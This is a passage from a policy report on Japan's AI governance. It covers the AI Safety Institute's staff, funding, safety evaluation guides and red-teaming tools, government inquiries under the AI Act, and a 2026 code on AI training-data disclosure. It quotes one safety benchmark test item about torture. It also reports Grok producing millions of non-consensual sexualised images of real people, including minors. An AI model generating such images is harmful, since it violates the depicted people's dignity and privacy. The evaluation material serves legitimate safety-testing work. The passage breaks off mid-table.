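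J-AISI had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time. The Cabinet Office's count of 31 includes people who also hold posts at IPA or RIKEN, so the full-time equivalent is below 31.

| When | Staff | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 30 | Actual |
| Fiscal 2026 (to March 2027) | 60 | Cabinet Office roadmap |
| Fiscal 2028 (to March 2029) | 100 | Cabinet Office roadmap |
| No date | 200 | Goal set by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi in December 2025 |

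Takaichi chose 200 to match the British institute. The roadmap reaches only half that number in three years.

To reach 60 staff, the Cabinet Office planned to borrow about 13 officials from other ministries by July 2026, for one or two years each, while J-AISI hired engineers and researchers. Even with all 13, J-AISI would still need to hire about 16 people. None of the borrowed officials' job descriptions mentions testing models. Five of the posts cover guidelines, data quality and certification for fields such as health care and finance, three cover security, three administration, one foreign liaison and one surveys of how people use AI. J-AISI says it has difficulty hiring because AI specialists are scarce and public-sector pay is limited. *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, a set of Cabinet Office slides from earlier in 2026, includes a government plan to change IPA's pay rules so that J-AISI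 could offer higher salaries.

J-AISI's funding has grown much faster than its staff. The Cabinet Office lists 380 million yen for J-AISI in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. A year later, the government set aside 8.8 billion yen, 23 times as much, to strengthen it. The Cabinet Office had also requested 680 million yen for fiscal 2026 to help J-AISI and its partners make AI agents more secure. Supplementary budgets are one-off, and in April 2026 officials were still looking for a stable source of funds.

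If the money grows 23-fold while staff double, much of it will probably go to outside organizations. AIST is to receive some for research on robots that work alongside people. According to METI (経済産業省), in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), another part passes from the Cabinet Office through METI and IPA to private contractors, who build tools and datasets. Contracting out the work produces tools quickly but leaves less of the expertise inside the institute.

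### The guides

J-AISI's main publication is its guide to evaluating AI safety, first issued in September 2024 for companies that develop or provide AI systems. It sets out ten perspectives from which to examine a system based on a large language model, and describes the desired state for each:

- control of toxic output
- prevention of misinformation and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk and unintended use
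- privacy
- security
- explainability
- robustness against unexpected inputs
- data quality
- verifiability

In March 2025, J-AISI added material on multimodal AI, which handles images or sound as well as text. On 7 July 2026, about three months after the ministries added AI agents to the Business Guidelines, J-AISI published version 1.20, which updates the perspectives and the example test items for agents.

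A companion guide from 2024 explains red teaming. For the March 2025 version, J-AISI tried the method on a prototype AI system and attached the detailed procedure and the resulting reports, so a company that has never attacked its own product can copy a worked example. J-AISI also published a survey of known attacks on AI systems that month, which red teams can use as a list of attacks to try.

The later guides are more about management. They cover data quality (December 2025), how to respond when an AI system causes an incident (January 2026), and how to appoint a chief AI officer and organise the work around that person (March 2026). J-AISI also helps run METI's panel on the Business Guidelines, so it is involved in the general guidance as well as the technical guides.

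### From a perspective to a score

Companies that read the evaluation guide still had to turn its perspectives into test questions, which takes expertise and trial and error. In September 2025 J-AISI therefore released the "AI safety evaluation environment", a free, open-source tool with datasets for applying the two guides. Companies can use it as it is or adapt the code.

J-AISI writes that it developed the tool. According to the Cabinet Office, J-AISI paid NEC and others to build what is probably the same product, a tool that automatically checks for harmful output, and then published it under its own name. Governments often buy software this way, but officials evidently didn't regard it as proof that J-AISI could build tools.

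One of the partner institutes, NII, has published a dataset called AnswerCarefully that shows how an evaluation works. J-AISI's own tool may use different questions, but the steps are similar. J-AISI (2025) gives this example from it:

1. **Perspective.** The tester starts from "control of toxic output", which covers information that helps people commit crimes.
2. **Test item.** The question is "Tell me how to torture someone." NII labels it at three levels: misuse, assisting illegal acts, and physical violence or abuse. It comes with a safe reference answer, which declines to answer questions about hurting people.
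3. **Answer.** The tester puts the question to the model and saves the reply.
4. **Judgement.** A person or another AI model decides whether the reply is acceptable.
5. **Score.** The tester repeats this for every question and calculates the shares of acceptable and unacceptable replies.

People wrote all 1,800 questions and reference answers in the second version of the dataset, without templates. Some questions concern specifically Japanese problems, such as the "ore-ore" ("it's me") scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. A dataset translated from English would probably miss these, so Japanese institutes can add something here that larger foreign ones don't.

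Of the dataset's 1,800 questions, 1,464 are for training models and 336 for testing them. The dataset divides harms into 56 specific categories, so each has about six test questions on average. The full test set is large enough to compare models overall, but six questions are far too few to establish that a model handles a particular kind of harm, such as physical abuse, well.

Judging the replies is also laborious. When NII had people evaluate 12 systems on the first version's 183 test questions, three experienced judges assessed each reply, making almost 6,600 judgements before they settled any disagreements. An AI judge is much cheaper, but NII acknowledges that automated evaluation is "not perfect".

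NII also ran an automated test of open models that can handle Japanese. Alibaba's Qwen2 and Microsoft's Phi-3 did well, and LLM-jp, from a Japanese research project that includes NII, did better than other domestic models. But NII labels LLM-jp "AnswerCarefully x 16" in its results, which suggests that its developers had trained it on questions from the same dataset. If so, its score partly reflects training on similar questions.

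A good score on questions about torture would be almost irrelevant to Hoshikawa, the invented staffing company. Its concern falls under fairness, where the guide's goal is output free of harmful bias and unfair discrimination. Hoshikawa would have to write its own test items for age bias.

### What business users said

Companies with far more expertise than Hoshikawa had similar trouble. In October 2025, J-AISI and several companies formed a task force to improve the evaluation environment. Its members tried the tool, and four outside experts gave their views. J-AISI published the results in April 2026 in its *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition)*.

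The most serious complaint was that no clear thresholds exist. A company can run the tests in J-AISI's tool and get a score, but nobody has established what score is good enough. The task force found that staff therefore often lack the confidence to decide, which can delay a company's use of generative AI. The Business Guidelines don't set clear thresholds either.

Members also found it hard to justify the expense. The return on safety work is difficult to quantify, so teams that want to use AI and departments that manage risk disagree about budgets. New kinds of attack add to the cost of keeping tests up to date.

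Their requests for the tool were more specific:

- more ready-made datasets for particular uses, and help with creating new ones
- warnings about critical risks at the top of the results
- an explanation of why the tool judged a reply as it did
- several AI judges instead of one, to reduce the bias and randomness of any single model
- repeated tests when a vendor updates its model
- coverage of AI agents and physical AI

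The last two matter most for everyday use. If Hoshikawa tested its hiring tool in April and the vendor changed the underlying model in June, the April score would be for a version no longer in use.

The experts suggested that companies should be able to use evaluation results as evidence of reasonable care, for example in a dispute after an accident. This would give companies an incentive to run the tests, which the business lobby had complained that soft law didn't provide. It could also encourage them to choose easy tests, unless someone set a minimum standard. The task force also wanted such standards, with a mandatory minimum and a recommended level for each risk scenario.

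The eleven companies that J-AISI names as members were atypical users. Five of them (Fujitsu, Microsoft, NEC, NTT and Preferred Networks) have also published Hiroshima reports, and NEC may have been assessing a tool it helped build. If companies like these found the tool hard to apply, a small firm with no AI engineers would probably get little from it. The task force left detailed decisions about new functions to fiscal 2026.

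### The industry working groups

J-AISI set up a working group in March 2025 to try out safety evaluation in real businesses. More than 30 organisations joined its four subgroups, which cover robotics, health care, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard).

Each subgroup chose practical cases, ran evaluations or demonstrations, and presented its results at two meetings during the year. The robotics group also made a video and exhibited at the International Robot Exhibition. The conformity group and a committee of experts studied how certification might work for teams of people and machines. J-AISI staff also discussed certification with standards bodies and companies in Europe.

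J-AISI's annual report describes these activities but gives no measured results, such as how many faults a health care evaluation found. The groups have at least brought industry experts together with AI testing experts. The task force's request for industry-specific datasets suggests that this collaboration is necessary.

Another project began in October 2025 to build shared Japanese benchmarks, or standard sets of tests. In the first months, its subcommittees worked on design principles and sample data. METI's plan would extend the work to categories including law, health care, robotics and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards).

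### Has J-AISI tested frontier models?

J-AISI has not published its own evaluation of any frontier model (one of the most capable models available), before or after release. Neither its annual report nor its July 2026 overview lists one. In the annual report, J-AISI notes that the British and American institutes work with companies to evaluate models, and concludes that Japan "also needs to explore cooperation" of this kind. The Cabinet Office has also said that J-AISI had not examined models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's opinions.

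The institute has signed memoranda of cooperation with two leading American developers, Anthropic on 29 October 2025 and OpenAI on 29 May 2026. Under the first, the institute and Anthropic share information and good practice on evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks, and exchange views on where AI is heading. According to J-AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026), the institute and OpenAI will explore cooperation on safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity, and exchange views on methods and on particular industries.

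Neither summary mentions access to unreleased models. The agreements may still lead to such access, because the Cabinet Office planned in April 2026 for J-AISI to evaluate new products from companies that had signed such memoranda. Its roadmap begins with building a place to run the tests. J-AISI would then examine whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons, produce deepfakes or infringe copyright.

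J-AISI has more experience of testing with other governments. It belongs to a network of ten institutes and government bodies, including those of the United States, the European Union, Singapore and Kenya. Britain coordinates the network, which has carried out joint test exercises. The Cabinet Office reports that Japan leads the joint testing. The second exercise, in 2025, dealt with evaluating language models across different languages. That summer, the network released reports on it and on a third exercise.

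These exercises are substantive technical work, and they matter for Japan because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Japanese. But their main purpose is to improve evaluation methods, and they do not show whether a model that a Japanese ministry or company is about to buy is safe.

In February 2026 the network published a document on what its members agree on and what remains open. They agree, among other things, that an evaluation should have a clear purpose.

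J-AISI has also worked with individual countries. It invited private Japanese security companies to join it in Singapore's red-teaming challenge in January 2026. On 8 and 9 October it held its first technical workshop with the South Korean institute. 日本時事新聞 reports that 30 people took part and that the Korean side presented its work on red teaming multimodal AI.

### Access and powers compared with Britain

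Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government ministry, publishes its own tests of leading models, and J-AISI has nothing comparable. In one test, the British institute found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

| | J-AISI | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Secretariat inside a public agency | Directorate of a ministry |
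| Staff | About 30 | Over 200, about 90 of them specialists |
| Early funding | 380 million yen (fiscal 2024 supplementary budget) | £100 million, about 20 billion yen |
| Unreleased models | No access mentioned in published summaries | Early access, if developers agree |
| Own tests of frontier models | None published | Published |

The staff and funding figures come mostly from the Cabinet Office. The budgets cover different periods, so they are only roughly comparable.

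Britain's advantage lies more in its staff and relationships than in legal power. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with the institute. It reversed that decision in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the Telegraph. Britain's AI minister then confirmed that early access would continue (*UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*, Japan Today).

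The episode is a warning for Japan because even if J-AISI hired enough staff to test a frontier model, an American company or the American government could still deny it access.

### Who uses the tools, and to what effect

J-AISI reports plenty of output, a little use by others and almost no effects.

| Product | Use by others that J-AISI reports | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation guide | Indirect, through the evaluation environment | None |
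| Red-teaming guide | Indirect, through the evaluation environment | None |
| Evaluation environment | Task force members tried it | A list of improvements to the tool |
| Survey of known attacks | An internal affairs ministry panel on AI security used it as reference material | None |
| Working groups | More than 30 organisations took part | None measured |

The annual report contains no download figures and names no company that has made the guides or the tool part of its routine checks. Anyone can download the guides, so companies may well use them without telling J-AISI. About 100 people attended the task force's public meeting in February 2026, in person or online, which shows some interest.

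The government's targets will not fill this gap, because J-AISI could meet them all without any company using what it produces. For its part of the new funding, METI set J-AISI targets of producing one guide, one risk-evaluation tool, three datasets and one evaluation program, and designing a certification scheme. METI's broader aim is to increase private investment in AI, but investment depends on so many other things that a rise would reveal little about the tools.

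Better measures would not be expensive. J-AISI could ask the task force's members each year how many products they tested with the tool before release, what faults they found and how many they fixed. GitHub also shows project owners how often people copy the code hosted there, though copying is weaker evidence than use.

The government could also create demand for J-AISI's tools through its own purchases of AI. The Cabinet Office reports that 180,000 government employees are using GENAI, the state's own generative AI service. J-AISI's annual report mentions no procurement rule that requires suppliers to use its tools. If ministries asked every AI supplier to submit results from the evaluation environment, J-AISI would learn which tests work in practice, and companies would have a commercial reason to run them.

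## Government inquiries under the AI Act and companies that did not cooperate

When AI harms someone in Japan, Article 16 of the AI Act lets the government look into the case. Officials can ask the company what happened and advise it to change, but they cannot make it answer. Since the Act took full effect in September 2025, ministers have publicly pressed OpenAI over videos of anime characters and X over sexualised images of real people. In November 2026, a government working group disclosed that some companies had not cooperated with an Article 16 inquiry.

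### What Article 16 lets the state do

The official English text of Article 16, from Japanese Law Translation, lists several tasks in one long sentence. In January 2025 notes for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills before they reach the Diet, the Cabinet Office explained how it meant to use them.

| What the state is to do | How the Cabinet Office expected to do it | Must harm have happened first? |
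|---|---|---|
| Collect information on how people develop and use AI, in Japan and abroad | Send questionnaires to companies and public bodies | No |
| Analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate development or use of AI infringed people's rights and interests, and consider countermeasures | Investigate the case and work out a response | Yes |
| Do other research that helps to promote AI | No example | No |
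| Use the results to give guidance, advice and information, or "take other necessary measures" | Warn people about cases that might infringe their rights; review existing rules | No, but officials must base it on the results |

The Cabinet Office gave examples of what would count as a wrongful purpose or an inappropriate method. Wrongful purposes include training a model on virus-writing methods so that amateurs can make malware, and cloning someone's voice to commit fraud. Inappropriate methods include carelessness. One example is a developer that knowingly trains on a pirate site and neglects to stop its model from producing near-copies of existing works. Another is an employee who types customers' personal data into an AI tool without knowing who will receive it.

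Suppose several applicants suspect that Hoshikawa, the invented staffing company, uses a hiring tool that gives older people lower scores. Relying on an untested tool might well count as an inappropriate method. But officials can analyse the case only if somebody's rights have been infringed, and the evidence for that is in Hoshikawa's files. Officials could instead request the files as part of their general information-gathering, which doesn't depend on harm.

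Article 7 would then require Hoshikawa to cooperate. Research institutes and citizens need only "endeavor" to cooperate, and the Cabinet Office said the wording is firmer for businesses because they play an important role in bringing research into everyday life. However, the Act sets no deadline for a reply and no standard for a sufficient one. It also doesn't let officials enter a company's offices, so if Hoshikawa sent back only a leaflet about its AI policy, they could do no more than ask again.

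A company that ignores a non-binding request may face guidance, recommendations or other measures, according to the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2025). The most likely result is therefore a further non-binding request. The AI headquarters has a separate power to ask for cooperation, which the Cabinet Office intended for hearings with outside experts, not for investigations of companies.

### OpenAI and Sora 2

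OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes videos with sound from written instructions, on 30 September 2025. Users soon posted videos with characters from Pokémon, Dragon Ball and Mario. On 6 October the Cabinet Office urged OpenAI to prevent copyright infringement, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). Comics Beat reported that the office's intellectual property secretariat sent the request online. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for both intellectual property and AI strategy, made the request public on 10 October.

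The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, gave more detail on television that Sunday, as The Japan Times (2025) reported. The government wanted OpenAI to seek permission from rights holders in advance, instead of leaving them to object. Taira called for a way to compensate them when their characters appeared. The government had also asked OpenAI to delete content at rights holders' request, and Taira said the company had complied.

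Deletion is the least demanding of these measures. The owner of a character has to find each video, and by then people may have watched and copied it. American copyright law also gives platforms good reason to remove infringing material when the copyright owner complains, so OpenAI may not have needed a request from the Japanese government to do so.

The request looks like administrative guidance, in which Japanese ministries steer companies through non-binding requests, rather than a formal step under Article 16. The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2* reported that politicians were warning of legal action under the article, which suggests that the government had not yet used it. "Legal action" also overstates what the article allows, since it carries no penalties. However, heise's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos* noted that officials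 could ask OpenAI to explain Sora 2's basic specifications, its filters and how it handles deletion. The answers could have shown whether OpenAI was preventing copies or only removing them after complaints.

Officials made the request six days after the product came out, without first having to establish that OpenAI had broken a law. That speed is an advantage of soft law. The effect of the request is much harder to judge. Taira's account is evidence that OpenAI did one thing Japan had asked for, but the company may have been responding to a backlash over copyright that began soon after the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged those complaints.

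### X and Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. On 24 December 2025, Musk announced that it could now edit images and video. Users asked it to alter images of real women and children to show them in bikinis or worse, and it often did, according to a summary of The New York Times' *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026). The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, puts the total at around 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, or about 250,000 a day, including 23,000 that probably depicted minors.

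On 16 January, Kimi Onoda, by then the minister for AI strategy, announced that the Cabinet Office had asked X for immediate improvements and that X had not responded, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). The office had also sent X written questions. Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that they concerned X's measures against deepfakes and other images that violate privacy, intellectual property or people's control over their own likeness.

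Onoda threatened "all possible options, including legal measures" if nothing improved. Kwaak (2026), in *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action*, called it Japan's sternest warning yet. But officials had a modest next step in mind. According to a Kyodo report published by Bernama, *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026), the government wanted X to report how it planned to deal with the problem, and might issue guidance based on the AI Act if it saw no improvement.

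Kyodo quoted a general statement from X that it removes "high-priority violative content", including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual nudity. The statement covers removing images after users post them, but the Cabinet Office had asked how X would stop Grok from making them. It is unclear from that month's reports whether X answered the questions or whether the Cabinet Office later issued guidance.

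The legal basis for the request is also uncertain. The written questions would fit the information-gathering part of Article 16, and the Cabinet Office is responsible for the Act. But Kyodo mentioned the Act only in connection with the guidance that might follow, so the original request may have been ordinary administrative guidance, like the request to OpenAI.

### Did Japan's request change Grok?

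The main change to Grok came on 14 January, two days before Onoda's announcement. xAI said it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, for both paying and non-paying users. It had already limited image generation and editing the week before, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

Other governments had been pressing X since the start of January. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that the French government accused Grok on 2 January of generating "clearly illegal" content. Reuters' *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026) reported that by 5 January, eleven days before Japan's request became public, Britain had demanded an explanation and its media regulator, Ofcom, had contacted both companies.

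Several of these governments could do much more than make requests. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026 (Tsimitakis, 2026, *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*). Ofcom opened a formal investigation that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (BBC, *Ofcom investigates Elon Musk's X over Grok AI sexual deepfakes*). California's attorney general was also investigating.

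xAI had already announced the change before Japan's public warning, so the warning cannot have caused it. A private request might have contributed, because the Cabinet Office may have contacted X before Onoda spoke. The reports do not give the date of that contact. Even if it came earlier, Japan would have been one of many governments making the same demand, and it had less power over X than most of the others.

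Tsimitakis (2026), in *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes*, credits the European Union with the restrictions. That is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it. In the same fortnight, X also faced two national bans, a British regulator, American prosecutors and a great deal of bad publicity, any of which might have been enough to prompt them.

The design of the restrictions is a better clue that hard law mattered. X said Grok would no longer generate images of real people in a state of undress "where it is illegal", according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). National Technology News' *Japan 'launches government probe' into Grok* also describes limits that depend on the user's location. This restriction protected people in Japan only as far as Japanese statutes prohibited the images,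 and the Cabinet Office's request could not extend that protection because a request doesn't make anything illegal. The "undressing" feature also reportedly remained available in other applications.

On 26 January the European Commission opened an inquiry into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Rankin, 2026, *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images*). The Commission did not accept that the restrictions had settled the matter, and it had already ordered that the evidence be preserved.

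### The companies that did not cooperate

The working group on the legal framework, which the Cabinet Office set up to review the AI Act, issued an outline of its conclusions on 18 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, the group wrote that the state had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that companies had not cooperated in some cases. It did not identify the companies or the inquiries.

X may have been one of them, since it had not replied by 16 January, but it may have replied later, or the group may have meant a different inquiry. The Japanese word the group used, *chōsa*, can mean either an investigation or a survey, and the Cabinet Office had planned to use Article 16 for both. The difference matters because ignoring a questionnaire about a company's use of AI is much less serious than refusing to explain how its product hurt people.

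The group also left out how many companies the government had approached, so the outline doesn't show whether voluntary cooperation is working. It would be working very well if three out of 300 companies had ignored a questionnaire, but it would have failed where it matters most if three out of four leading developers had refused to describe their safeguards.

The admission is probably accurate, although the group had some reason to stress failures because it was arguing for compulsory reports with penalties for companies that refuse. Officials had little reason to invent evidence that companies were ignoring the government's own Act, which was little more than a year old. Companies that refused had probably also breached their duty under Article 7, since Article 16 is in the chapter of the Act that lists the state's "basic measures".

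Members had already discussed the weaknesses of Article 16 at their first meeting on 28 October. The published minutes do not identify the speakers. According to 日本時事新聞, one view was that voluntary information-gathering works only in some places, and that it might be time to require some disclosures by law. Another was that the article presupposes harm and is not meant as a sanction, which raised the question whether the state could ask for reports when there was only a risk of harm.

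This second point matters most for the most capable models. An inquiry can at least help prevent more degrading images after a tool has produced some, but if a model could help someone attack a power grid, officials need the information before anyone tries. Members also noted that industry-specific laws mostly regulate how people use AI, so they don't cover the stage when a developer is building and experimenting with a model.

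Voluntary information-gathering worked at the group's own hearing on 11 November, where NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part. The Cabinet Office later published the papers of four companies and withheld those of Sakana AI and OpenAI. All six companies had good reason to attend, because the group was discussing rules that might apply to them. Article 16 depends on companies volunteering information about harm they may have caused, which they have much less reason to do.

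A legal duty doesn't guarantee answers either. In June 2025 the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch asked X for data under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to give data to researchers who meet certain conditions. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*, X refused, saying the project was not related to the risks listed in the law. AlgorithmWatch maintains that it met the conditions. But a regulator can enforce a binding duty after a company refuses.

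### What naming a company could achieve

During the policy discussions on the AI Act, some participants suggested publishing the names of businesses that do not cooperate. Oh-Ebashi reported in autumn 2025 that no formal mechanism for this existed. Japan already uses publicity as a sanction, but it has no settled procedure for deciding when to do so. Minister Kiuchi named OpenAI within days of the request, and Minister Onoda told reporters that X had not responded. Ten months later, the working group kept the companies in its outline anonymous.

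Naming companies would work best against those that depend on their reputation in Japan. If the government announced that Hoshikawa had refused to explain its hiring tool, its clients might leave and job applicants might avoid it. Ministries could also ask a named company for an explanation before buying its products. Publishing the names would also help companies that cooperated, because nobody could then suspect them of having refused. Journalists could ask the named companies for their side of the story, which they cannot do while the government withholds the names.

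Naming companies that do not cooperate could be unfair. A company may have a defensible reason for not answering, such as a trade secret or a badly worded question, and bad publicity that X would barely notice could do lasting damage to a firm of 300 people. The government could reduce this risk by taking a comply-or-explain approach to inquiries, in which it sends its questions in writing with a deadline, warns the company before naming it, and publishes the company's reasons next to its name. Even without naming anyone, the Cabinet Office could publish how many companies it approached in each inquiry and how many replied.

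Publicity puts much less pressure on a company like X. By the time Onoda named it, governments around the world had been criticizing X for two weeks, and tens of millions of people in Japan were reportedly still using it. More criticism was unlikely to change the company's decisions. Naming a company also doesn't produce the missing information, take a product off the market or compensate the people in the images.

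The working group's members raised the problem of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, when nobody knows who developed them. In those cases, a government can't send the developer a questionnaire or shame it by naming it publicly.

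## The 2026 disclosure code for generative AI and intellectual property

In August 2026 the government adopted a comply-or-explain code on generative AI and intellectual property. A company that accepts it publishes which of the code's three principles it follows and why it doesn't follow the others. Since 26 October, the Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat has kept a public list of these companies with links to their statements. This makes their refusals to follow a principle public, whereas companies that ignored the government's AI inquiries have stayed anonymous.

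The code is soft law and covers anyone who offers generative AI to the public in Japan, including overseas operators, as Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* reported. It addresses training data and intellectual property protection but not safety testing, so a company could follow every principle without checking whether its model helps people build weapons.

### What companies should disclose

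Under Principle 1 of the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, a company describes its models, training methods and types of training data on its website. It also names its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, and gives their purpose. It then reports on its protective measures:

- whether its crawlers respect paywalls and robots.txt, a file in which website owners tell crawlers what to leave alone
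- how it avoids pirate sites
- whether it keeps training logs for a certain period
- how it tries to prevent infringing output
- where rights holders can complain

The answers can be very short. In the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, the secretariat's model answer on training logs is "Keep logs for the duration of use". A rights holder could not tell from this how long the logs will be kept.

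Principles 2 and 3 deal with individual requests. Suppose an illustrator who posts her work on her own website finds an AI-generated image that closely resembles one of her drawings. Under Principle 2 she could proceed like this:

1. She gives reasons to believe that she is taking or preparing legal action, such as a lawsuit or mediation. Her lawyer can also make the request.
2. She states what she will use the answer for and promises not to use it for anything else.
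3. She gives the address of the page that shows her drawing, and explains why she is asking.
4. The company tells her whether its training or testing data include that address. If it only provides a service built on another company's model and cannot answer, it names the model's developer.

An artist who asks a company about her drawing would learn less than she probably wants to know. In the Cabinet Office's draft of 18 August, which an expert panel approved with minor edits, the typical request is about whether a crawler covered a website's domain. A footnote rules out asking whether it collected a particular work. A "yes" would therefore show that the company had collected data from her site, but not that it had trained a model on her drawing. That could still help her, because in a Japanese copyright dispute she would have to show that the AI-generated image was based on her work as well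 as similar to it.

Principle 3 gives a similar right to people who generate something with AI and then notice that it resembles existing content. They submit the output, their prompt and the address of the similar content, and promise not to use the answer to start legal proceedings. The draft calls for replies within a "reasonable period" under both principles, without setting a deadline. Companies may charge a fee or limit the number of requests, as long as this does not discourage people from asking.

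No principle requires a company to reveal trade secrets or security information. This exemption is meant to keep companies from becoming too cautious, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, a Kyodo report on the draft.

### What counts as an explanation

The draft is fairly strict about explanations for not following Principles 2 and 3. If a company says it has no system for answering requests, it must also say when the system will be ready. If it cites a clause in its terms of use that excludes such requests, it must also explain why it wrote the clause. Showing, with evidence, that disclosure is technically impossible does satisfy the rule.

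According to the minutes in 内閣府's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026), a panel member speaking for start-ups asked on 18 August how far a small company could cite a lack of money as a reason. Officials replied that it would be difficult to accept cost as the only reason.

However, nobody checks the explanations that companies publish against these rules. Under the secretariat's filing form, officials check that a company is in business and that its acceptance appears at the web address it gave. They do not review whether its statement is consistent with the code, nor do they answer outsiders' questions about the statement. A company with a poor explanation therefore appears on the same list as one with a good explanation.

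That leaves readers to judge, but the code also asks them not to criticise a company immediately just because it omits some Principle 1 items. The request is understandable, since companies might not file if every omission drew complaints. But public criticism is the main pressure that a comply-or-explain code can put on companies, and the government is asking people to use it sparingly.

### The dispute over the draft

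The secretariat received 2,161 comments between 26 December 2025 and 26 January 2026, including submissions from 99 companies and organisations, according to its summary of the consultation. Some respondents wanted binding rules from the start, and others wanted the government to begin work on a law if a certain number of companies ignored the code. One suggestion was a machine-readable format, so that people could compare companies' answers. 内閣府's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第12回）* (2026) also lists papers that publishers, commercial broadcasters and the recording industry submitted for the panel's April meeting.

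Companies mostly thought the draft required too much. ABEJA and ten other AI companies argued that Principles 2 and 3 had no equivalent in the EU AI Act and that the code did not fit the Hiroshima reporting framework. The Japan Internet Providers Association supported transparency in general but objected that a model's architecture is intellectual property. The Japan Association of New Economy asked which article of the AI Act the code was based on and what would count as a good explanation. The final text still refers only to the "spirit" of the Act.

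The revisions went largely the companies' way. The secretariat:

- stated that the code is not legally binding
- extended the exemption for trade secrets to security information
- added the rule that technical impossibility counts as an explanation
- excluded subcontractors, pure researchers and many systems that run only on a customer's own data

The last change fixed a problem that the ABEJA group had raised in its joint opinion of January 2026. The draft would have applied to any business with an AI chatbot on its website, so Hoshikawa, the invented staffing company, would have had to publish details of a model it knew little about. The final version normally excludes a chatbot that answers Hoshikawa's clients using only the company's own data.

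In one revision, the secretariat made the code stricter by deleting an exception for open-source software that both companies and rights holders had questioned. The consultation lasted a month, compared with a few days for the second AI Basic Plan, and changed the text considerably.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the new version. Yosuke Okada, the founder of ABEJA and a member of the panel, also said it was easier for AI companies to follow. He asked the government to make sure public tenders and stock-exchange listing reviews did not turn the code into an excessive burden.

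Critics saw the same changes as a retreat. *Shimbun Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran the headline *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* ("Generative AI regulation gutted", 2026) and complained that the government had neglected the protection of rights. V (2026) reported in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* that many Japanese internet users were glad of the effort, but some doubted that large foreign companies would comply without penalties.

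Another panel member, Atsushi Okada, questioned how far companies would answer voluntarily under Principle 2 when a dispute was under way or about to start. A company that says "yes" to the illustrator may be handing evidence to someone who is about to sue it. The draft also lets companies decide how to respond when they are the opponent in the case. Rights holders are therefore least likely to get an answer when their dispute is with the company they are asking, which is when they most need one.

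Officials replied that the illustrator might sue the person who published the image rather than the AI company, in which case the company would have less to lose by answering. They also said that some AI companies had disclosed information in lawsuits abroad without a court forcing them to, and that the government would have to consider legislation if voluntary answers proved insufficient. The draft also states that rights holders can use existing tools in Japanese civil procedure, including court orders to produce documents.

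The ministers argued that a voluntary code could protect rights without slowing AI down. Kimi Onoda, the minister for intellectual property strategy, said on 25 August that she hoped safe use would lead to more use and then to more development. In October the digital minister, Furukawa, promised to follow up on the filings and update the code as needed.

### The first five filings

To file, a company publishes its acceptance and its position on each principle, then emails a form to the secretariat. As a rule, it should review the statement every year. According to *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026), five companies filed on the first day: ABEJA, Google, Truth-Science, By My Side Labs and SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops language models.

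These five were the only ones on the list when the secretariat updated it on 27 October. OpenAI was absent, although the government had asked it a year earlier to protect Japanese characters from its video tool Sora 2. Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI were also absent, as were NEC and NTT, which have both published Hiroshima reports. The list reflects a single day, and the secretariat warned that new filings could take time to appear, so absence from it does not mean that a company refused.

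The table compares Google's filing with that of SB Intuitions.

| Item | Google | SB Intuitions |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Generative models and services offered to the public in Japan | The Sarashina3 series and other models |
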